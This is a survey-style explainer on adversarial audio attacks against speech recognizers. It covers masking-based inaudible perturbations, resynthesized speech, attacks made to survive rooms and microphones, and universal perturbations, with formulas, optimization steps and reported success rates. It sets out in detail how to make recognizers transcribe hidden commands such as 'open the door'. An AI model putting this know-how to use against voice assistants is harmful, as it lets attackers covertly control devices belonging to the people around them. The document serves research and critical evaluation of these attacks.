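Carlini and Wagner ended their paper with four questions. The most practical was whether adversarial audio can work when played over the air. Their examples could survive added noise or MP3 compression if they accepted a louder perturbation, but did not work when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. They conceded that this limited the real-world threat, but they expected others to overcome the problem because attacks on images had already progressed from digital files to printed pictures in front of a camera. Hidden voice commands already worked through loudspeakers.

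Carlini and Wagner also asked whether universal perturbations exist for audio. They had computed each perturbation in their experiments for one recording and one target phrase, which took minutes or an hour. Other researchers had found a single perturbation that makes an image classifier wrong on almost any picture. The equivalent in audio would be a sound that someone could play over any speech to make a recognizer transcribe it as a chosen phrase.

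Whether the attack would transfer to other recognizers was just as uncertain. If one perturbation can fool several recognizers, an attacker can compute it on a model they own, without the target's parameters. On images this works often enough to make black-box attacks possible and to complicate defences. All of Carlini and Wagner's results came from one network, so they had no evidence either way for speech.

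Carlini and Wagner's last question concerned defences against adversarial examples, which, as far as they knew, researchers had tested only on images. They argued that a method that makes networks robust in general should also help on audio, so speech recognizers could serve as an independent test of it.

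## Making the change inaudible to people

Carlini and Wagner kept their perturbation quiet by capping its largest sample. A cap of this kind usually hides changes to images, but Qin and colleagues confirmed with listeners that it does not hide changes to audio. The cap is the same throughout a clip, while people's ability to hear the change depends on the sound around it. In a clip that peaks at 10,000, the mean level of −31 dB allows every sample to change by up to 282. A loud vowel drowns out much of that. In a pause, where room noise might move the samples by only 20 units, a change of 282 is 23 dB louder than the noise, and listeners hear it as hiss.

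The cap also ignores frequency. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond $L_p$ clipping*, point out that cutting off a waveform at a fixed height distorts it and can create harmonics, extra tones that people find unpleasant. The cap can allow audible noise in pauses while forbidding changes nobody would notice during vowels, such as fairly loud noise at nearly the same frequency as a louder tone.

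### The masking threshold, step by step

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect known as frequency masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that people would not hear. An attacker can instead add sound that the recording masks, which still changes the numbers a speech recognizer computes.

To find out how much they could add, Qin and colleagues computed a masking threshold for the original recording:

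1. Cut the clip into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), each starting 512 samples after the last. A Fourier transform gives the strength of the sound in each window at 1,025 frequencies, about 7.8 Hz apart.
2. Convert the strengths to decibels and shift the scale so that the strongest component is at 96 dB. A file has no loudness of its own until someone plays it, so the method has to assume a level.
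3. Pick out the maskers. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in quiet (the faintest level people can hear in silence) and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that follow the ear's own resolution.
4. Compute how far each masker raises the threshold at the frequencies around it.
5. Add up the contributions of all maskers and the threshold in quiet, as energies, to get one threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$ in each window.

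Step 4 uses an empirical rule. For a masker of $P$ decibels at position $b_m$ on the Bark scale, the threshold at position $b$ is

$$T(b)=P-6.025-0.275\,b_m+\begin{cases}27\,(b-b_m) & b\le b_m\\ \big(-27+0.37\max(P-40,0)\big)(b-b_m) & b>b_m\end{cases}$$

Take a single tone of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, which is about 8.5 Bark.

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone playing |
|---|---|---|
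| About 850 Hz (one Bark below) | 4.0 dB | 44.6 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.4 dB | 71.6 dB |
| About 1,170 Hz (one Bark above) | 2.8 dB | 59.4 dB |

The tone hides more above its own frequency than below it, and the louder the masker, the further its effect reaches upwards.

The perturbation goes through the same transform, with the same shift in decibels, to give its level $\bar p_\delta(k)$. The penalty counts only the part above the threshold:

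$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{1025}\sum_{k}\max\big(\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big)$$

In the example, a component of the perturbation at 1,000 Hz and 65 dB adds no penalty, but a quieter one at 850 Hz and 50 dB does, because it is 5.4 dB over the threshold. Because the logarithms made the gradients unstable, Qin and colleagues dropped them and compared energies instead. The resulting penalty is far larger for one large excess than for many small ones.

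Two simplifications make the threshold conservative. Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a pure tone, although noise-like sounds mask more strongly. They also left out temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones just before or after it. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which uses nearly the same penalty to protect people's voices from speech synthesis systems, also leaves out temporal masking.

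### Fooling the recognizer first, then hiding the change

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recognizer, so the loss is simply minus the log of the target sentence's probability, with no alignments to sum over. The whole objective is

$$\text{minimize } \ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),t)+\alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

Minimizing both terms from the start worked badly because a perturbation strong enough to change the transcript began far above the threshold and was hard to reduce without losing the target sentence. Qin and colleagues therefore split the optimization into two stages.

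The first stage resembles the Carlini–Wagner attack. With $\alpha=0$ and a cap of 2,000 on the largest change, it takes 1,000 steps along the gradient's sign. The attacker checks the transcript every ten steps. If it matches the target, the attacker lowers the cap to 80% of the largest change so far or of the old cap, whichever is smaller.

The second stage removes the cap. For 4,000 more steps, only the masking penalty limits the perturbation, so it can grow louder wherever the speech masks it. The penalty's weight, $\alpha$, starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, $\alpha$ rises by a fifth if the attack still works, and every 50 steps it falls by a fifth if the attack has stopped working. The longer interval after a failure gives the optimizer time to make the attack work again before the penalty is reduced.

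A separate first stage may not be necessary. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) attacked a different recognizer using a single loop that started with a low masking weight and raised it after a run of successes. They found a working example in 95.5% of attempts, compared with 94.5% when they penalized the Euclidean norm instead.

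### Scaled gradients on a hybrid recognizer

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had used masking differently a few months before Qin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They attacked Kaldi, a hybrid recognizer whose neural network only estimates how likely each of many small phonetic units is in each frame. A separate search then uses a dictionary and a grammar to find the most probable words.

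One attack scales the gradient using hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. For each window and frequency, it calculates how many decibels remain between the current change and the threshold, adds a tolerance $\lambda$, sets negative results to zero and rescales everything to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the gradient by this factor stops further changes where the current change already exceeds the threshold by $\lambda$ or more. A second, fixed factor favours changes where the threshold is high. In the attack on Lingvo, by contrast, the optimizer may exceed the threshold anywhere if this brings the transcript close enough to the target to outweigh the penalty.

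Schönherr and colleagues also chose the timing of the target sentence before they started, using a Kaldi routine called forced alignment. It finds the stretches of the recording that best suit each sound of the target. With $\lambda=20$ dB, this reduced the word error rate against the target from 64% to 36% and made the noise less perceptible.

The tolerance controls a steep trade-off. These are the results for speech after 500 iterations:

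| Tolerance $\lambda$ | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

Even the strictest setting left some of the change above the threshold, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies. Strict settings could still succeed with more iterations. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000, between 2% and 9% of attempts failed, depending on the tolerance and on whether the carrier was speech or music. Running 500 iterations on a ten-second clip took under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

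Masking penalties can be used against recognizers that read raw audio samples. The penalty of Qin and colleagues transforms $\delta$ separately and needs only a gradient from the recognizer. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adds a masking penalty to its loss against Wav2Vec2, which reads raw samples. Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2021 that masking attacks cannot work on such recognizers, because the attacks adjust gradients inside the recognizer's own frequency analysis, which these models lack. Schönherr's team agreed when Abdullah's team asked them, but the argument applies to the attack on Kaldi and not to the penalty of Qin and colleagues.

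Abdullah and colleagues' own solution was to rescale each frequency of the perturbation to the threshold and convert the result back into a waveform. It succeeded on all clips with DeepSpeech and on 76% with Wav2Letter, a raw-audio recognizer. In each of six comparisons, at least 83 of 100 listeners found the Carlini–Wagner audio noisier than the new audio. Nobody compared the new audio with the original, so the test provides little evidence about whether people can hear the change.

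### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and gave each a target sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered clips exactly as their targets, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error.

The listening study recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person did 20 tasks in one of three tests and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

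| Test | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Chose the original as more natural in a pair | 50% (expected by chance) | 66% | 82% |

The first row is the strongest result for the attack. Someone who hears one clip on its own has little reason to suspect it, and the gap between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When the clips were played side by side, people could still detect some difference. If listeners heard the difference in some pairs and guessed in the rest, then choosing the original 66% of the time means they heard it in about a third of pairs (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). The question about identical clips gives a smaller gap, probably because someone who is unsure can answer "identical" but still guess correctly when forced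 to choose.

How often listeners report noise in clean audio depends on the other clips in the test. When Qin and colleagues repeated their study with louder adversarial examples, designed to work in simulated rooms, listeners reported noise in 6% of clean clips, down from 19%. People seem to judge clean speech more leniently once they have heard obvious distortion.

Several things could explain why some of the masked change remains audible. The penalty discourages the change from exceeding the threshold but doesn't prevent it. A 128-millisecond window can hold both a loud syllable and the silence before it, and the threshold for the whole window may let noise into the silent part. The formulas also assume average hearing and a particular volume. Qin and colleagues did not test which of these mattered.

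Ettenhofer and colleagues tested a more detailed masking model, which separates tones from noise, on 25 friends and colleagues and got a less favorable result. Listeners called 36% of the masked examples clean, compared with 82% of the originals and 14% of examples made with a Euclidean norm. They judged 44% of masked clips identical to the original, compared with 90% of true copies and none of the Euclidean examples. When asked to pick the original from a pair, they chose correctly 80% of the time with either attack. The survey's audio player showed a small picture of each waveform, which may have helped them.

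The same study shows that a perturbation's norm is a poor measure of how audible it is. The masked perturbations had a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 7.1 dB, compared with 22.7 dB for the Euclidean ones. People noticed the masked noise less, even though it had roughly 37 times as much energy relative to the speech.

Online studies also don't control the listeners' equipment or hearing. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore recommends using a soundproof room and controlled headphones to support any claim that a change is imperceptible. Schönherr and colleagues had already tested listeners this way. They asked 30 people to rate attacked clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100 next to the original, and excluded three whose ratings were unreliable. The masked versions scored significantly higher than versions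 made without thresholds, but listeners usually still preferred the original. The masked versions often scored above 80 and close to the original for only one of the nine recordings, which was of twittering birds. Schönherr and colleagues argue, however, that a real victim would have no original to compare with.

### Resynthesized speech

All these attacks add something to a recording. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead present an untargeted attack that breaks speech down into a description, alters that description and generates new speech from it.

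The first component is WavLM-Large, a network that learned from large amounts of speech to describe each short frame as a list of numbers. The second is HiFi-GAN, a vocoder, which turns such descriptions back into sound. If $E$ is the first network and $V$ the vocoder, the attacked audio is

$$x'=V(E(x)+\delta),\qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|}\le 0.1$$

Here $\delta$ changes the description and never touches the waveform directly. The attacker keeps both networks fixed and adjusts $\delta$ in 50 steps to solve

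$$\text{minimize } \log p(y\mid x')+\lambda\left[\frac{\text{TV}(E(x)+\delta)}{\text{TV}(E(x))}+\beta\,\frac{\text{HF}(x')}{\text{HF}(x)}\right]$$

The first term lowers the probability of the correct transcript $y$. TV measures how abruptly the description changes from frame to frame, and HF measures the share of the sound's energy above 6,000 Hz. Both guard against artefacts, with the original recording as the reference. None of the terms uses a masking threshold.

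Liao and colleagues computed the gradients on Whisper-small, one of OpenAI's open recognizers, which took about ten seconds per clip. The model's word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. When they removed the attack term and kept the rest, the rate was 6.6%, so the resynthesis itself adds few errors. The same audio also caused errors on models that were not used to make it, with rates of 53% on Whisper-large and 42% and 40% on two CTC recognizers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. In a small trial, they played 100 sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with phones. The error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech.

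On undefended Whisper-small, some older attacks did as well as resynthesized speech or better. But on four versions of the model trained to resist adversarial noise, resynthesized speech still caused error rates of 67 to 71%, while the best of the waveform attacks reached 30 to 39%. None of the four had been trained on resynthesized examples, so it's unclear how long this advantage would last against a defender who expected them.

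Three programs that predict listeners' quality ratings scored the attacked clips slightly lower than the originals, for example 3.53 against 3.71 on one of them. Ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs indistinguishable and found no significant distortion in 92% of attacked clips heard alone. The 86% isn't comparable with the 76% for masked noise. Qin and colleagues included pairs of identical clips, which their listeners called identical 85% of the time. Liao and colleagues report no such control, and ten people who tend to answer "no difference" would also produce this result.

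### Same words, same voice or same sound

The masking threshold cannot show whether resynthesized speech sounds the same as the original, because it applies to the difference between the two waveforms, which can be large even when they sound identical. For example, delaying a steady 500 Hz tone by one millisecond, half its period, puts every peak where a trough was. Subtracting the original from the delayed tone then leaves a tone with twice the amplitude of either, although nobody could tell the original and delayed tones apart by ear. A vocoder can shift the fine timing of a waveform in much the same way.

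The remaining option is to test the clips on people, and the result depends on what they are asked. The least demanding test is whether they still understand the same words, and attacks pass it easily. In the soundproof room, 22 listeners had a word error rate of 12.59% on the original clips and 12.61% on Schönherr and colleagues' attacked clips. Liao and colleagues' volunteers had a rate of 5.47% on the resynthesized speech. But speech can be plainly noisy and still intelligible. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners transcribed every attacked clip correctly, including types that they almost never called clean.

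Asking listeners whether two clips sound identical is a much stricter test, and even the masked attack passed it less often than true copies did. An attacker probably doesn't need to meet this standard when the listener hears a stranger's voice only once.

The speaker's voice matters when the listener knows who is talking, and it is the least tested of the three. Additive noise mostly leaves a voice recognizable to people, but a vocoder regenerates the whole voice from features of both the speaker and the words. Liao and colleagues show one clip whose pitch curve and spectrum closely follow the original's, with a correlation of 0.97 between the spectra. They did not ask listeners whether the speaker was the same person, or run a speaker verification system like the one Dar and colleagues used on DeepSpeech attacks.

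## Attacks that survive compression, rooms and microphones

Apart from a few small playback trials, the attacks described so far gave the recognizer an exact digital file. When an attacker targets a phone across a room, the file may first go through MP3 compression, and then the loudspeaker, the room's echoes, background noise and the microphone all change the sound. *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording of "this is for you" as "power off". When the same recording was played through a loudspeaker, the transcript became "this is fo youd".

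### What happens between the file and the recognizer

Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. To measure this effect without echoes, Chen and colleagues placed several devices half a metre from a high-quality loudspeaker in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with sound-absorbing material. Between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, the response varied by 6 dB on an iPhone 8 and by 3 dB on a Samsung S7. The devices' frequency-response curves had similar overall shapes, probably because manufacturers tune these microphones for speech. Even this mild distortion broke the Carlini–Wagner examples, leaving wrong characters in every transcript.

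A room adds echoes, which are delayed and weaker copies of the sound. Its impulse response $h$ is what a microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single sharp click. For any other sound $x$, the microphone receives the convolution of $x$ with $h$:

$$x_h(n)=\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h(k)\,x(n-k)$$

where $M$ is the length of the impulse response in samples. Suppose there is one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and eight samples later, which is half a millisecond at 16 kHz. A tone of 1,000 Hz repeats every millisecond, so its echo arrives exactly out of step and halves the tone's amplitude. At 2,000 Hz the echo arrives in step and raises the amplitude to 1.5 times the original. If someone moves the microphone so that the echo's detour grows by 17 cm, the delay becomes one millisecond and the room amplifies the 1,000 Hz tone too.

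Real rooms produce many echoes. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) simulated one room in which sound took 0.4 seconds, or 6,400 samples at 16 kHz, to fade by 60 dB. The effect also depends on distance. Chen and colleagues found that at half a metre the direct sound dominated, and an office, a corridor and a home had similar frequency curves. At eight metres the echoes were stronger relative to the direct sound, and the office and corridor curves differed. The drop in volume with distance did not by itself harm the attack, because the recognizer normalizes the volume of its input.

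Timing matters as well. A recognizer cuts its input into frames, and a microphone that starts recording a few milliseconds earlier shifts every cut.

### Why a minimal perturbation is lost

When an attacker minimizes the perturbation, the target sentence ends up only slightly more probable than the next candidate, so a small disturbance can change the transcript. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change the transcript of normal speech could still destroy their attack. Speech carries the same information over many frames and frequencies, but a minimal perturbation depends on thousands of small changes reaching the recognizer with the right strength and timing.

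MP3 compression should be especially damaging to attacks that use masking thresholds, because these attacks put their changes in the part of the recording that the encoder discards.

### Averaging over transformations

One general remedy is expectation over transformations. The attacker picks a collection $G$ of distortions that the sound might undergo, such as different rooms or random noise, and minimizes the average loss over all of them:

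$$\text{minimize } \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[\ell(f(g(x+\delta)),t)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|<\epsilon$$

The attacker cannot compute the average over every possible room, so they draw one or more distortions at random for each gradient step. They can easily compute the gradient through echoes, because raising sample $m$ of the file by one unit raises sample $n$ at the microphone by $h(n-m)$.

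Schönherr and colleagues' method was inspired by work on images, in particular a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

A simplified example shows why robustness makes a perturbation louder. Suppose an attack succeeds if the strengths of two tones at the microphone add up to at least 1. Room A multiplies the high tone by 1.5 and the low tone by 0.5, while room B does the reverse. The quietest perturbation that works in room A plays the high tone at strength 0.6 and the low tone at 0.2 (0.9 + 0.1 = 1). The same perturbation fails in room B, where the total is only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Playing both tones at 0.5 works in either room but takes 25% more energy. A wider variety of rooms leaves fewer perturbations that work in all of them, so the quietest one is usually louder.

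### Substituting a gradient for compression

MP3 compression needs a different method because it rounds numbers. If a step rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 10, both 23 and 23.1 become 20, so the true gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input. The attacker can instead use the real rounding when computing the loss, but treat it as the identity (output equals input) when computing the gradient. If a higher output would lower the loss, the attacker keeps raising the 23 until it passes 25 and rounds to 30.

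Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to survive MP3 compression. They compressed the altered audio, computed the CTC loss on the result, and applied the gradient to the uncompressed audio as if the encoder had changed nothing. They acknowledged that individual gradient steps were probably wrong but found that the errors averaged out over many steps.

The examples that survived MP3 compression needed about 15 dB more distortion. Carlini and Wagner also used expectation over transformations to make examples that withstand random noise at −30 dB, which added about 10 dB of distortion. At the attack's mean distortion of −31 dB, the largest change to a clip that peaks at 10,000 is 282. The added distortion would raise that to about 1,590 for MP3 (about 5.6 times as large) and 890 for noise (about 3.2 times). None of the examples worked through a loudspeaker and microphone.

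### Simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues applied expectation over transformations to echoes. They generated 1,000 random rooms for fitting and 100 for testing, varying room size, reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. They then attacked the Lingvo recognizer with full-sentence targets on 100 LibriSpeech clips.

Qin and colleagues began the optimization with one random room per step and lowered the cap on the perturbation as long as the attack worked. They then raised the cap by 300 or 400 units and counted an example as successful only if it worked in every room in a random set. Finally, they added the masking penalty from their earlier attack.

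| Audio played in the simulated test rooms | Transcribed exactly as intended | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31% | 15.4% |
| Robust attack, cap raised by 300 | 63% | 14.5% |
| Robust attack, cap raised by 400 | 65% | 13.8% |
| Robust attack with masking | 50% | 23.0% |

The intended transcript is what the speaker said for unaltered speech, and the attacker's target for the attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack and the masked attack from the previous section, neither of which was fitted to rooms, both scored 0%. Lingvo produced the exact intended transcript about twice as often for the robust attack as for unaltered speech in the same rooms. The attacker has an advantage in this comparison because a speaker doesn't adjust each syllable to the recognizer.

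Listeners could easily hear the perturbations. All of them heard noise in the robust examples, and 83% still did after masking, compared with 6% for unaltered clips. In direct comparisons, listeners judged the masked examples different from the originals 71% of the time. In 19% of cases, the optimizer never found a masked version that worked in eight random training rooms at once.

The rooms were simulated, and the simulation covered only echoes, leaving out the loudspeaker, the microphone and background noise. The test rooms came from the same simulator and range of settings as the rooms used for fitting. Qin and colleagues say their examples do not fully work over the air.

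Schönherr and colleagues made examples that worked in real rooms, although they optimized them using only simulated rooms. They attacked the hybrid recognizer Kaldi and described each box-shaped room with ten random numbers: three for its dimensions, three for the loudspeaker's position, three for the microphone's position and one for the reverberation time. The examples worked at distances of metres, and even when the microphone received only reflected sound. Examples fitted to simulated rooms were more robust than those fitted to measured impulse responses, which suggests that the variety of the rooms matters more than the realism of each one. They assume an attacker who can compute many examples in advance and keep the most robust, so a typical example may do worse.

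### Songs and short phrases through real loudspeakers

Other researchers had played targeted attacks through loudspeakers before Qin and colleagues published their simulations. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in songs, and *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) hid short phrases in music. Chen and colleagues later extended the range to several metres. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) attacked the more recent Wav2Vec2 model.

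| Attack | Recognizer | Distance and room | Reported success | Audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | 1.5 m, meeting room of 16 × 8 m | 60–96% of words | About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m, meeting room | 10 of 10 plays for each selected example | 32–56% heard something abnormal |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSpeech | Up to 6 m, office | 90% | Added sound imitates background sounds such as music |
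| Protopopov | Wav2Vec2 | Not stated | 4 of 10 plays | Heard as noise |

The success rates in the table measure different things. For CommanderSong, Yuan and colleagues counted the share of words that Kaldi recognized correctly. One of their two playback commands has ten words, and the best loudspeaker reached 90% on it, an average of one wrong word per play. That could mean nine plays in ten were perfect or that none were. Chen and colleagues list a success rate of 78% for CommanderSong, which matches the mean of the attack's six word-level results.

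Yuan and colleagues added random noise to the song during optimization, rather than modelling echoes, so that the command would survive different loudspeakers and microphones. This made the perturbation much louder. For the same two commands, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 15 dB when they fed the file directly to Kaldi but under 2 dB for playback, where the perturbation had about 70% as much energy as the song. None of the listeners could make out any words of the commands. Many who noticed something odd blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% thought the noise came from the song. Music may therefore help disguise a command even when listeners can hear the change.

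Yakura and Sakuma did include echoes, using 615 impulse responses from existing databases. They also limited the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which playback distorted less, and added random noise during optimization. Their targets were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", each hidden in two four-second music clips. The attacks with a 100% success rate had signal-to-noise ratios from 0.2 to 13.4 dB.

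Modelling the echoes made the perturbation quieter. For "hello world", an attack with only the frequency limit and random noise also worked, but its signal-to-noise ratio was about −4 dB, so the perturbation had more energy than the music. Adding the impulse responses raised the ratio to 9.3 dB for one piece of music and 11.8 dB for the other. Removing the frequency limit or the random noise made the attack fail entirely.

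Yakura and Sakuma's perfect success rate is less impressive than it looks because they chose which examples to report after testing them. For each combination of music and phrase, they played 500 intermediate examples ten times each in the test room, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that had worked every time. Although the optimization didn't require access to the room, this selection did, so the experiment doesn't show how often a new example would work on its first play in an unfamiliar room.

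In the listening test, 25 people heard each of the six clips. None identified the phrase unaided, and at most two people per clip picked it from a list of eight. Yakura and Sakuma call the examples "almost unnoticeable to humans", although about a third to a half of the listeners heard something abnormal. The test did not include the unaltered music, so some of those reports may not have been caused by the attack.

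Chen and colleagues had better results at longer distances. They started from a small set of impulse responses measured with different devices in different places, then used domain adaptation to remove features of the perturbation that suited only those measurements. The attack's 90% success rate fell only to 85.5% on average in most settings where an obstacle blocked the direct path. The attack needs a fairly quiet room, with speech at least 25 dB above the background noise. A version with better sound quality kept the 90% rate up to three metres.

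In a study with 50 volunteers, up to 99.5% of responses reported no change in the words. This measures whether people understood the hidden command, not whether they heard the perturbation, which Chen and colleagues designed to resemble a sound people might expect in the background.

### Playback attacks in 2026

Protopopov's attack on Wav2Vec2 combined most of these methods. He simulated over 700 rooms, filtered out frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce poorly, shifted the audio randomly in time and added a masking penalty. Each optimization step used all the rooms. He then played each finished example ten times through a small portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop.

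The best example produced exactly the target transcript in four plays, with an average word error rate of 9% against the target. With so few plays, the result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Room simulation mattered most. Without it, the attack never succeeded and the word error rate was 87%. The word error rate was 24% without the random time shifts and 20% without the frequency filter.

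The attack was unexpectedly more reliable with the masking penalty. An example made without the penalty had a word error rate of 44% and never produced the exact target. But longer optimization could explain the improvement. Protopopov raised the penalty's weight only after an example had worked in all the simulated rooms, so the masked version took 11.5 hours, compared with one hour for the unmasked version, and he did not run the unmasked attack for as long. He stopped well short of his intended masking weight because the number of steps grew exponentially, and the perturbation was still audible as noise.

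A simulated room never exactly matches the real one. Physics-in-the-loop search avoids this problem by playing each candidate through real equipment and using the result to choose the next candidates. Akagaki, Tajima and Ono (2026) combine this with an evolutionary algorithm in *Physics-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Adversarial Attack to Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Their attack is black-box and uses only the recognizer's final output, without probabilities or gradients. Such a search is slow. At about 13 seconds per play, the pace of Yakura and Sakuma's tests, 10,000 trials would take 36 hours. The search also fits the perturbation to the equipment and room used, so success there is not evidence that the perturbation would work elsewhere.

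Ultrasonic and laser attacks avoid audible sound by exploiting the microphone. *DolphinAttack* (2017) puts spoken commands on an ultrasonic carrier, and the microphone's circuits convert them back into ordinary speech frequencies. *LaserAdv* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a laser to inject an adversarial perturbation.

### Whether one attack can do everything

No attack described here has been inaudible, targeted at full sentences and reliable in unknown rooms all at once. Qin and colleagues came closest, but only in simulation, with a 50% success rate and noise that most listeners heard. Schönherr and colleagues showed that an attack prepared only in simulated rooms can work in real ones. They could add masking to their method, and they describe the result as inconspicuous, a weaker claim than inaudible. They note that Szurley and Kolter's masked playback attack had been tried only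 in an anechoic chamber.

Later researchers still treated the problem as unsolved. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that perturbations at audible frequencies remain detectable by ear, and *Hearing Without Noticing* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier black-box attacks in the physical world. Both groups propose alternatives, so they have an interest in emphasizing the weaknesses of earlier work, but the listening tests support their criticism.

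An attacker can probably ease the conflict between the three goals. Yakura and Sakuma's perturbation became quieter when they modelled echoes, so knowing more about the playback conditions can reduce the noise an attacker needs. An attacker may also be able to leave the noise audible if listeners blame it on a poor loudspeaker, as many of Yuan and colleagues' listeners did.

Untargeted attacks survive distortion much more easily, because any errors the distortion adds to the transcript don't work against the attack. Even distortion that weakens such an attack may leave most of its effect. When Liao and colleagues passed their resynthesized speech through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, the word error rate on Whisper-small fell only from 75% to 68%.

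## One perturbation for many recordings and many models

To use the Carlini–Wagner attack, an attacker needs the recognizer's parameters, a copy of the recording and up to an hour of computing time for each clip. Nobody can prepare a perturbation this way for live speech, and companies rarely publish the parameters of their commercial recognizers.

An attacker with a universal perturbation does not have to compute a new one for each recording. An attack that transfers from a model the attacker owns can be built without access to the target model. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered clips to the target and uses its outputs to decide what to change next.

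### Fitting one sound to thousands of clips

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single sound that would garble DeepSpeech's transcript of almost any English recording. The attack was untargeted and white-box. Because a misspelt word or two is little use to an attacker, they counted a success only if the character error rate exceeded 50%. The character error rate is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the original clip's transcript into the altered clip's, divided by the length of the original transcript. If DeepSpeech transcribes the original clip as "open the door", which has 13 characters, the altered clip's transcript must differ by at least seven edits.

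With $C$ for the recognizer, $\epsilon$ for the cap on each sample and $p$ for the share of clips the attacker wants to spoil, the perturbation must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon,\qquad P_x\big[\text{CER}(C(x),\,C(x+\delta))>0.5\big]\ge p$$

The fitting procedure builds $\delta$ up from one clip after another:

1. Start with $\delta=0$ and take the first training clip.
2. Add $\delta$ to the clip. If the transcript is already more than half wrong, go to the next clip.
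3. Otherwise, find a small extra change $r$ that spoils this clip too. The optimizer takes gradient-sign steps that raise the CTC loss of the original transcript, with a penalty on the size of $r$.
4. Add $r$ to $\delta$ and clip each sample of the result to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$.
5. After going through all the clips, measure the success rate on a separate set. Repeat until it reaches $p$.

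Neekhara and colleagues trained a perturbation about nine seconds long on 5,000 clips from Common Voice, cutting it or padding it with silence to match each recording. They tested it on clips they had not used for training, first with DeepSpeech and then with a recognizer based on WaveNet, a different network design.

| Largest change per sample | Mean relative peak level | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on the WaveNet recognizer |
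|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −42 dB | 56% | not reported |
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

At a cap of 300, the success rate on DeepSpeech was almost the same for training clips (89.5%) as for unseen ones (89.1%). The perturbation therefore exploits a property of the recognizer that hardly depends on what the speaker says. Random noise with the same cap damaged DeepSpeech's transcripts far less. Neekhara and colleagues do not report this comparison for the WaveNet recognizer, so ordinary noise may account for part of the 63%.

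They call the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" but did not run a listening test. Its level of −32 dB is close to the average for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in that attack's recordings two thirds of the time.

### Forcing the same words on every recording

A targeted universal perturbation has to make the recognizer ignore whatever the speaker says and output a fixed phrase. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, fitted such perturbations by minimizing the loss for one target $t$ over the whole LibriSpeech training set $D$, which has about 281,000 recordings:

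$$\text{minimize } \sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(f(T(x,\delta)),t\big)\quad\text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

$T$ is how the attacker applies the perturbation. Lu and colleagues either overlaid a four-second sound on the start of the speech or played it before the speech. In most experiments they set $\epsilon$ to $2^{15}$, the full range of 16-bit audio, because they wanted to know whether such perturbations exist and did not try to make them inaudible.

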